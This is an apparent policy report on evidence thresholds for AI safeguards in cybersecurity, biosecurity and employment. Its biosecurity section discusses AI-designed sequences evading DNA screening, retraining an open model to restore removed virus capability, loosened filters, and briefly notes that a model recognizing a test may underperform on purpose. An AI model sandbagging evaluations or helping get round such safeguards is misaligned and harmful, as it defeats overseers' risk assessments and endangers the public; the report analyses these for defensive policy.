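A government shouldn't wait for every row to show a tilt toward attackers before tightening, because losses confirm the test results only after much of the damage has happened. Strong test results and a growing backlog of repairs are enough to justify measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a few months of restricted access to the most capable models or money for maintainers. The readings from late 2026 meet that standard. Before placing a lasting limit on what developers may release, a government should also see exploited flaws or losses rising, with some evidence that AI is the cause, because such a limit would also take tools away from defenders. In late 2026 exploited flaws were probably increasing, but investigators had not shown that AI was responsible, and nobody had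 a reliable figure for losses.

Before relaxing a measure, a government needs the later measurements broken down by type of organization, because the total may have improved for large companies while clinics did worse. Low readings while a measure is in force don't show that it is no longer needed, since attacks may be rare only because the measure works. A government could test whether it is still needed by giving access to one more group of users at a time, then waiting at least as long as attackers normally take to exploit a new flaw. If attacks on small organizations do not rise, it can admit the next group. This works only for access that the developer can withdraw, so permission to release a model's weights should come last.

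## What would show that biosecurity safeguards are still sufficient?

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so a government can check its worries about AI and hacking against repair records, decoys and reported losses. It has almost no comparable data on biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero.

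Suppose, to use invented numbers, that such attacks would happen once a century on average without AI, and that AI makes them three times as frequent. The chance of a decade without an attack would fall only from about 90 percent to 74 percent. An attack-free decade would be likely either way, so officials could learn very little from one. The first clear sign of the higher risk might be an outbreak, which would come too late to guide a decision.

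Researchers can't fill this gap with direct tests, because they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. Trials instead use harmless substitutes or stop at a written plan, and the people who run them withhold details that could help an attacker.

A biological plan also does no harm until somebody gets the materials and makes the procedure work by hand, whereas a model that finds a software flaw can write the attack and carry it out over the internet. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, therefore expects the danger to grow gradually as models help with more of the work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that policymakers may be surprised by what should count as dangerous, as well as by when it appears. A mistake would also be harder to correct than in cybersecurity, because a pathogen copies itself and no vendor can issue a patch.

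### The safeguards in order

A person who wanted AI's help with a biological weapon would first face the model's safeguards. The model may refuse to answer, and the company may notice the conversation and close the account.

The most capable version of a model may also be closed to the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that some companies are also slowing the public release of AI agents that can run specialized biological software.

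Outside the AI company, a supplier of synthetic DNA may check the order and the customer's identity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

If all of this fails, doctors or wastewater monitoring may detect the disease early, and drugs and vaccines may limit the damage. In an outbreak whose cases double every week, detection three weeks earlier means one-eighth as many cases. Drugs and vaccines take longer to arrive. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut that to 100 days. Both safeguards also work against natural outbreaks, so a government has reason to fund them even if AI adds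 little danger.

### How the layers combine

Suppose three barriers stop 90, 80 and 50 percent of the attempts that reach them (these numbers are invented). If the barriers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or 1 percent. If the second barrier weakens and stops only 40 percent, the share becomes 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3 percent. The number of successful attempts triples although two of the three barriers work as well as before.

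Real barriers probably don't fail independently. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a skilled person, who is more likely than others to get past each barrier. The table shows how many attempts get past each one.

| | Skilled people (10% of attempts) | Everyone else (90%) | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First barrier | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Second barrier | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Third barrier | 95% | 45% | 50% |
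| All three | 34% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The averages in the last column are the same as before, so an inspector who tested the barriers one at a time would still calculate that 1 percent gets through. The true figure is almost four times as high, and skilled people account for more than 90 percent of the successes.

Safeguards may share weaknesses other than skill. If many DNA suppliers use the same screening software, a flaw in it affects them all. An AI model that helps with several steps of a project could also weaken several barriers at once.

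Anterola and colleagues add that a barrier protects against only one route. Even perfect screening of DNA orders would not stop an attacker who did not need to order DNA. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, and each works 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help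 without that safeguard.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody told them which procedure or materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

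The result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

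The AI group made more partial progress. Its members did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

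After seeing the main results, the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Gains of this size could in principle multiply, since a factor of 1.4 at each of five steps would come to 5.4 overall. The trial showed no sign of this, because the same model gave a factor of only 1.3 for completing all three core tasks.

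The modest effect is surprising given how well models do on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026). But experts write such questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so persuading novices to use it more might not have changed much.

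The trial's conditions differed from a real attack in ways that could push the result in either direction. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy materials, or combine the tasks into one project, but a real attacker might have more training and more than eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the study.

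The trial also can't show how much help a novice would get from a current model. It began with models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last two weeks. By December 2026 all of these models were several generations behind. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Even a much larger effect might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely. They were judging a result nobody has observed, but they evidently thought that other obstacles would remain.

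### Written tests and expert trials

Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 computer-based study that found a much larger effect than the laboratory trial. On eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This does not mean that AI would make them four times as likely to produce a virus. Earlier, an OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly because the studies measured different things.

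Some researchers think the need for practical skill gives less protection than the laboratory trial suggests. Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that models could already guide a user accurately through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. If they are right, lack of information is no longer much of a barrier. But a user still has to get correct instructions and carry them out, and the novices in Hong's trial often failed at one or the other.

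A newer trial provides weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Participants wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, and graders looked for 14 elements that a successful plan would need. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, citing the small number of participants and one extreme result, but these are reasons to doubt any conclusion from the trial, including that one. Comparing a model with a rival also shows only whether releasing it makes things worse, so if both models help attackers equally, the comparison shows no difference.

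Most of the evidence on how much AI helps trained people comes from companies' own tests. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, protocols written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators judged the next version, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be due to chance. A model that recognizes a test may also do worse on purpose.

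Scores on written tests have kept rising. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the best models in Anterola's comparison scored about 52 percent and expert virologists about 22 percent. Models had overtaken the experts some time before, so a trigger set at expert level on this test would already have fired and would give no new warning.

Trained people may matter more than novices for the next few years because they already have many of the practical skills that models can't supply, so they need less help to become dangerous. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mainly information, while an organized group can combine that information with its own skills and equipment. An insider at a laboratory can get around many of the usual checks. The large laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so even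 a precise null result would have left trained people untested.

### Testing the safeguards themselves

SecureBio independently tests how often models refuse hazardous requests and answer harmless ones, using 542 questions written by specialists. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of this test on models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5, 2026. Most scores barely changed, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless questions to 57 percent.

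That change probably helped legitimate researchers. It also shows that a developer can change a model's behavior after release, so a test from launch day goes out of date. A similar change could make a model more willing to answer dangerous questions, and users would have no reason to report it. Regular retesting is cheap compared with a laboratory trial, and a government could require it for as long as a model stays on sale.

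Companies have good reasons to loosen their filters. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent because the filter was stopping too much harmless work. It still blocked work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology.

A filter for rare events can block many innocent people. Suppose a million people ask biology questions and ten of them intend harm. A filter that catches 95 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones would stop nine or ten attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Cutting the wrongful blocks by 85 percent would spare 8,500 of those users. The safety of that change depends on whether the filter still catches 95 percent of dangerous requests, which the number of blocks doesn't measure.

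Monitoring has the same limitation, because the number of people a company catches doesn't show how many it missed. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) covers Anthropic's September announcement that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. If Anthropic judged these cases correctly, its monitoring works at least some of the time, and people with training do seek this kind of help. To estimate how many such users a company misses, outside testers could pose as suspicious users and count how often it noticed them.

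None of this applies to a model that people can download and change. The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest ability with these viruses by training the model further. They also cite a review of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Barriers outside the model matter more when its own safeguards can fail this easily.

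### Screening DNA orders

Screening software usually compares an order with known dangerous sequences. AI can weaken this safeguard by designing sequences that look different from all of the known ones but may work similarly.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs recognized the original proteins well, but some missed many of the altered ones. After software makers fixed their programs, they caught on average about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to still work.

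The repair is encouraging because it shows that defenders can find a weakness and fix much of it before anyone is known to have exploited it. But about 3 percent of the most worrying designs still got through, and the researchers estimated which designs would work because they did not make them. The figure also covers only the software, not how well a supplier checks its customers.

Any test of the safeguards will also need repeating. In one evaluation that Chan and colleagues describe, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading screening. A result from 2025 therefore has limited value for judging safeguards against the models of late 2026.

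The share of orders that suppliers screen matters as much as the software. If suppliers that handle 80 percent of orders use software that catches 97 percent of dangerous sequences, and the rest don't screen, the system catches at most 0.8 × 97, or about 78 percent of dangerous sequences. It would catch a smaller share if attackers chose suppliers that don't screen.

Governments have been slow to close this gap. The 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, but private buyers could still go elsewhere. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the funding condition and called for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances.

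Britain issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on suppliers if the European Parliament and the member states approved it. A legal duty for every supplier would do more than a funding condition, since an attacker is unlikely to be spending a federal grant. Inspectors would still need to place test orders, because a supplier can have good software and ignore its warnings.

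### Acting when the danger is unproven

Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, published in May, describes trials with human participants, expert testing and several written tests, which did not settle whether the model would give dangerous help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5 later that year, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of high capability.

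A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a danger has a reason to improve its tests, because poor tests leave it with safeguards it may not need. The precaution in these cases was also a fairly small burden, because both companies still released their models. Researchers bore much of that burden when filters blocked harmless questions.

Anthropic has a higher threshold for help with novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Its judgments about this threshold have become harder to defend with each generation of models. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called the decision "much less clear" than before. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

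Anthropic had changed the wording of the threshold shortly before, in what it calls a clarification. Under the older version, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In April 2026 Anthropic had acknowledged that, read literally, this described many existing models, but argued that the literal reading missed the risk it cared about. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, reports that a model now has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

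The new wording may well be better, since a threshold that every recent model crosses can't guide any decision. But Anthropic changed the wording just as its models reached the old threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether the change clarified the threshold or weakened it. It would help if Anthropic published in advance which test results would count as crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that its current policy doesn't do this and leaves the decision to the report on each model.

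Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also puts that model above the lower threshold and below the higher one. It argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as the recent Fable models.

Comparing a model only with its predecessor is reasonable for one release, but doing so for every release is risky because small increases compound. If each of five releases is 10 percent more capable than the last, the fifth is 61 percent more capable than the model that preceded all five. Each model also needs to be measured against the same fixed standard.

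The judgment on Mythos 5.2 in November shows how hard that is. Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on harmless substitute problems with the model's help. In the results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

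Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees but asks what result would have changed the decision, and doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in advance. That doubt seems justified, because the time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next while feasibility stayed low, and the company had not published a rule for weighing one against the other.

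MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1, points out how much these decisions depend on tests with people. To its knowledge, Anthropic last introduced a new automated test for this threshold in May 2026. Trials with experts are more realistic, but they take weeks to organize, so a company can't repeat them every time it changes a model.

### Why there is no agreed threshold

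Anterola and colleagues wanted to replace such judgments with a number that would apply to every company. For cybersecurity, they multiplied the number of attempts by the success rate and the average damage, and could check at least some of their assumptions against data. They gave up on producing a threshold for biology that a government could use now.

Nobody has seen enough sophisticated attacks to estimate how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people would die. Experts can estimate the chance that a hypothetical attacker would complete each stage, but no later event can show whether those estimates were right. Combining the estimates in a computer simulation shows how uncertain the result is but does not reduce that uncertainty.

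Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that could serve instead. It would need to leave room for scores to rise, be accepted across the field and cover the whole path from idea to attack. No existing test meets all three requirements. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning. The virology test is better but covers only part of the work. Anthropic's expert trials cover the most, but they aren't standardized and outsiders can't repeat them. The researchers found no test for delivery, the last physical stage.

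The companies' written thresholds are not enough to show whether safeguards are still sufficient. The lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are similarly worded, and all involve help for people with limited expertise or resources. But words such as "significant" and "meaningful" allow different companies to reach different conclusions from the same result. The companies also have much larger disasters in mind than California's SB-53, which treats more than 50 deaths from a single incident as catastrophic. A threshold based on their wording would therefore be triggered later than the law implies.

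The paper specifies a future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be met if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a limit set in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success, so it would be enough for one run in ten to show more than a doubling. Most of the improvement would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as getting materials and laboratory work, because more help with planning changes little while those remain difficult.

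Under such a rule, poor measurement can trigger action by itself. Hong's estimate for the three core tasks was a factor of 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, a common choice for ratios, its 90th percentile is about 1.9, just below the trigger. A larger trial with the same central estimate would have a narrower range, putting its 90th percentile well below the trigger. This seems sensible where the potential harm is severe, since a company could avoid unnecessary restrictions by paying for better evidence.

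### What "sufficient" could mean

Without an agreed threshold, a government could still ask whether the safeguards keep the danger from rising above its level before AI. Let *u* be the factor by which AI raises an attacker's chance of success, and *x* the share of attackers whom the model's safeguards turn away. Those attackers can still use the internet, so their chance returns to its old level and does not fall to zero. The average chance, compared with the level before AI, is

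(1 − x)u + x = 1 + (1 − x)(u − 1).

If safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers from getting the model's help, an uplift of 1.4 raises the overall danger by 4 percent, and an uplift of 5 raises it by 40 percent. Better refusals shrink these increases but can't bring the danger below its level before AI. To offset a 40 percent increase, barriers outside the model, such as DNA screening, would have to let through about 29 percent fewer attempts than they did before. The formula assumes that AI doesn't lead more people to try and that skilled attackers are no better than others at getting past refusals. Both assumptions probably understate the danger.

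People who think the evidence is weak can point out that no public trial has shown AI enabling a novice to complete the laboratory work, and that filters have obstructed a lot of legitimate biology. If *u* is close to 1, strict safeguards in models prevent little harm. People who favor precaution can reply that the largest trial did not rule out a factor above 2, that it tested models that are now out of date, and that trained attackers might gain more than novices. Both sides describe the evidence accurately and disagree mostly about who should bear the risk while it remains uncertain. Because the harm can't be reversed, the earlier argument about waiting favors keeping safeguards that impose little burden.

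That supports refusals for the most dangerous requests, vetted access to the strongest models and compulsory DNA screening, as long as legitimate researchers can get approval quickly. It doesn't by itself support a ban on biological AI, which would also slow work on the vaccines and other defenses that the last two layers depend on.

Relaxing those safeguards would take much better evidence than anyone had in late 2026. The laboratory trial would need to be repeated with current models and many more participants, including some with training. Independent testers would have to show that refusals, monitoring and DNA screening still work against the same models. They should also have the same test team try to get past several layers in turn, using harmless substitutes, because the barriers in the hypothetical example looked sound until someone counted the attempts that got past all three.

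## Can help for workers wait until job losses are visible?

Employment is the easiest area in which to wait for evidence, because a government can replace a lost wage a few months late. Sarma and colleagues argue that displacement, wages and productivity all show up in statistics, so officials can match the help to the damage instead of guessing from forecasts. Waiting also makes the money less likely to go to the wrong people. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of a training subsidy for radiologists, which would be wasteful if AI turned out not to threaten their jobs.

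Support payments that arrive late don't make up for every loss. Young people who can't get a first job in their field lose experience as well as pay, and graduates who start work during a recession tend to earn less for about ten years.

Sarma and colleagues attach two qualifications. First, if AI quickly automated a large share of office work, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs wouldn't appear in time. Second, it takes years to set up help, including funding for larger unemployment benefits, places in retraining programs, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. They also argue for starting early because voters may stop supporting public investment in AI if nobody deals with the job losses.

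### The evidence in late 2026

US employers were hiring few people in 2026 but also laying off few. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an attempt to count the jobs that employers never created. The Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, found that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If those jobs had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, there would have been 33.4 million, or about 1.5 million more.

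That number depends on the assumed path. If white-collar growth would have slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 anyway, for instance as the population aged, the gap disappears. The count of actual jobs is more reliable. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But that count doesn't show the cause either, and the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. RAISE US also has a reason to look for AI job losses, since it exists to deal with them. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

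Payroll records show more clearly who is affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, roughly how much of the work a language model could take over. It finds no widespread job losses up to June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment grew by about 4 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

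Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces tasks instead of helping people do them.

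AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. Exposed occupations began to diverge from others around the time of the pandemic, before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Unemployment-insurance records also show the risk of unemployment rising in exposed occupations from early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies.

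Two US Census Bureau working papers report lower employment among the young workers most exposed to AI. *You're (not) Hired* (2026) reports, from government records, that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent over ten quarters in the industries most exposed to AI. Interest-rate policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points at first and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

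Other studies find little or no effect on workers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey and found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records through December 2024. Chatbots had spread widely, but earnings and hours had not changed. Another version of the study, *Large language models small labor market effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, even in early-career jobs.

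These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't unemployed, so the loss appears in earnings but not in the unemployment rate. The Danish records also end 18 months before the ADP data, and the American gap grew in those months. Still, the Danish result is a good reason not to assume that wide use of AI must quickly reduce employment.

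### Why missing hires are hard to see

A layoff usually leaves a record, such as a benefit claim or an employer's notice to the state, but no one files anything when a company decides not to replace someone who retires. The person who would have got the job may stay in school, take worse work or stop looking. Fairlie and Wu found that graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher when it includes those who want a job but aren't counted in the official rate, though this wider measure showed no significant rise in 2026 either.

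Job advertisements may be an unreliable substitute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may lead employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Hiring rates can also mislead, because hiring and the workforce can shrink together. If an industry with 100,000 young workers hires 20,000 a year, its hiring rate is 20 percent. If it shrinks to 88,000 and hires 17,600, the rate is still 20 percent. Something similar happened in the data behind *You're (not) Hired*, where the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because the workforce had become smaller.

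The data also arrive at very different speeds.

| Study | Data end | Published | Problem for a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | September 2026 | Unemployment misses people who settle for worse jobs |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | August 2026 | A private company owns the data |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | Mid-2025 | May 2026 | Almost a year old |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | March 2026 | More than a year old |

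Early figures can be wrong as well. According to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), the government reported 165,000 new jobs for October 2026 and raised its August and September figures by a combined 84,000. A trigger that used the first, lower figures might have released money by mistake. Early figures can also be too high. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted jobs in March of that year by 911,000. Waiting for corrected figures avoids some mistakes but adds months of delay. Figures can also be missing, as in October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the household survey and left that month without an official unemployment rate.

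### Two existing triggers

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule in 2019 for starting automatic payments to households early in a recession. Let *u*(*t*) be the average US unemployment rate over the latest three months. The rule gives a signal when

*u*(*t*) − min{*u*(*t* − 1), …, *u*(*t* − 12)} ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

In past recessions, the signal usually came within a few months of the start. It came again in the summer of 2024. The unemployment rates for May, June and July were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent, an average of 4.13. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.6 percent, so the difference was 0.53 percentage points. But the economy kept growing, and Sahm pointed out that part of the rise came from more people looking for work. If Congress had adopted the proposal, households would have received payments meant for a recession even though there wasn't one.

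For AI, the larger problem is that only a fast rise in unemployment triggers the rule. Suppose the 1.5 million missing jobs had built up evenly over three and a half years, and everyone who would have held one was counted as unemployed. In a labor force of about 170 million, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.9 percentage points in total but only 0.25 points a year, too slowly to trigger the rule.

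The rule would do better in a sudden disruption. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, covers three levels of disruption that Anthropic outlined for the US job market. In the headline case, one in five white-collar jobs would be lost over four years, or about 1.6 million a year if there are 31.9 million such jobs. If the losses were steady and none of the workers found other work, the rule would give a signal in the eighth month, after about a million jobs had gone.

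The other trigger is already law. Since 1970, a federal-state program has added up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. The basic test uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of jobs covered by the insurance. This rate must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and at least 1.2 times its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can add a test based on the total unemployment rate, which must average at least 6.5 percent over three months and at least 1.1 times its level in the same months of either of the previous two years.

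Suppose a state has 6.6 percent unemployment, up from 6.2 percent a year ago and 5.8 percent two years ago. The rate is 1.06 times last year's but 1.14 times the rate two years ago, so the state passes the second test. If unemployment then stays at 6.6 percent for two years, both ratios fall to 1 and the extra weeks stop, although jobs are no easier to find. After the recession of 2007 to 2009, so many states faced this problem that Congress temporarily let them look back three years. The program had also started slowly. In June 2008, six months into that recession, it was still operating in very few states, and Congress created separate emergency benefits.

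Neither trigger suits the pattern in the 2026 data. Graduates who have never had a job can't claim regular benefits, so the insured rate doesn't count them and extending those benefits wouldn't help them.

### Proposals for AI-related support

Brookings, a Washington think tank, observes that AI's effect on the economy was barely on the federal agenda before 2026. Proposals have since multiplied, but the debate has focused more on what to offer workers than on what evidence should trigger the help. Sarma and colleagues name signals to watch but set no threshold for any of them. The Argument opposes AI-specific programs and favors making unemployment insurance ready for any kind of shock. Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, call for preparation even though AI's effect on jobs is unclear. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026)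 argues that this uncertainty is no excuse for not helping workers now. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on the economy, would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown.

Setting a threshold for support would not be easy. Suppose Congress had promised help once young workers in exposed occupations fell 15 percent behind their peers in ADP's data. The July 2025 data would have met that threshold on the measure Brynjolfsson and colleagues use now. Their earlier method, which adjusted for shocks to individual companies, gave a gap of 13 percent for July, below the threshold, and 16 percent for September. The gap can also grow when less exposed occupations add jobs. If jobs there had stayed level instead of growing 10 percent, the gap would be 11 percent today, with just as few young people in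 exposed occupations.

A law could instead pay only people who lost work because of AI, but then someone would have to establish the cause. Under the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program, workers got income support and retraining if the Labor Department certified that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Equitable Growth (2026) describes it as the longest-running US policy for workers displaced by a particular cause. Certifying AI as the cause would be harder, because a company can cut staff for several reasons at once, and officials can't certify a job loss when AI leads a company not to hire in the first place.

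### What has to come first

Payments to workers can wait for evidence of job losses if the system that sends them already works. Most places on retraining courses can wait too, because until losses appear nobody knows which workers need them or what to teach. Small trials are worth running earlier, since they show which courses lead to jobs. RAISE US is starting with programs in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

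Data collection can't wait, because a survey that begins after the disruption has no earlier figures for comparison. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. A monthly count of young workers by occupation would be more useful, because the change so far has come through hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data from ADP because official US sources don't collect this detail or have samples too small for precise estimates.

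Legislators also need to decide in advance who qualifies for help. According to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, millions of people whom AI may affect would get no benefits under present rules. Congress faced the same gap in March 2020 and created a program for self-employed people and others without enough work history, but states had to set it up during the emergency. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud across the pandemic unemployment programs at $100 billion to $135 billion.

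In 2020, Congress first wanted to replace each person's lost wages, but the states couldn't do this even with money and legal authority, because many of their computer systems couldn't calculate the amounts. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, and many people received more than they had earned at work.

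## How can a trigger be written so that it leads to action?

In March 2020 governments knew that workers needed help, but they struggled to deliver it because they had not prepared a response. AI policy more often fails at an earlier stage, because nobody is obliged to act when a model does something that experts once called alarming.

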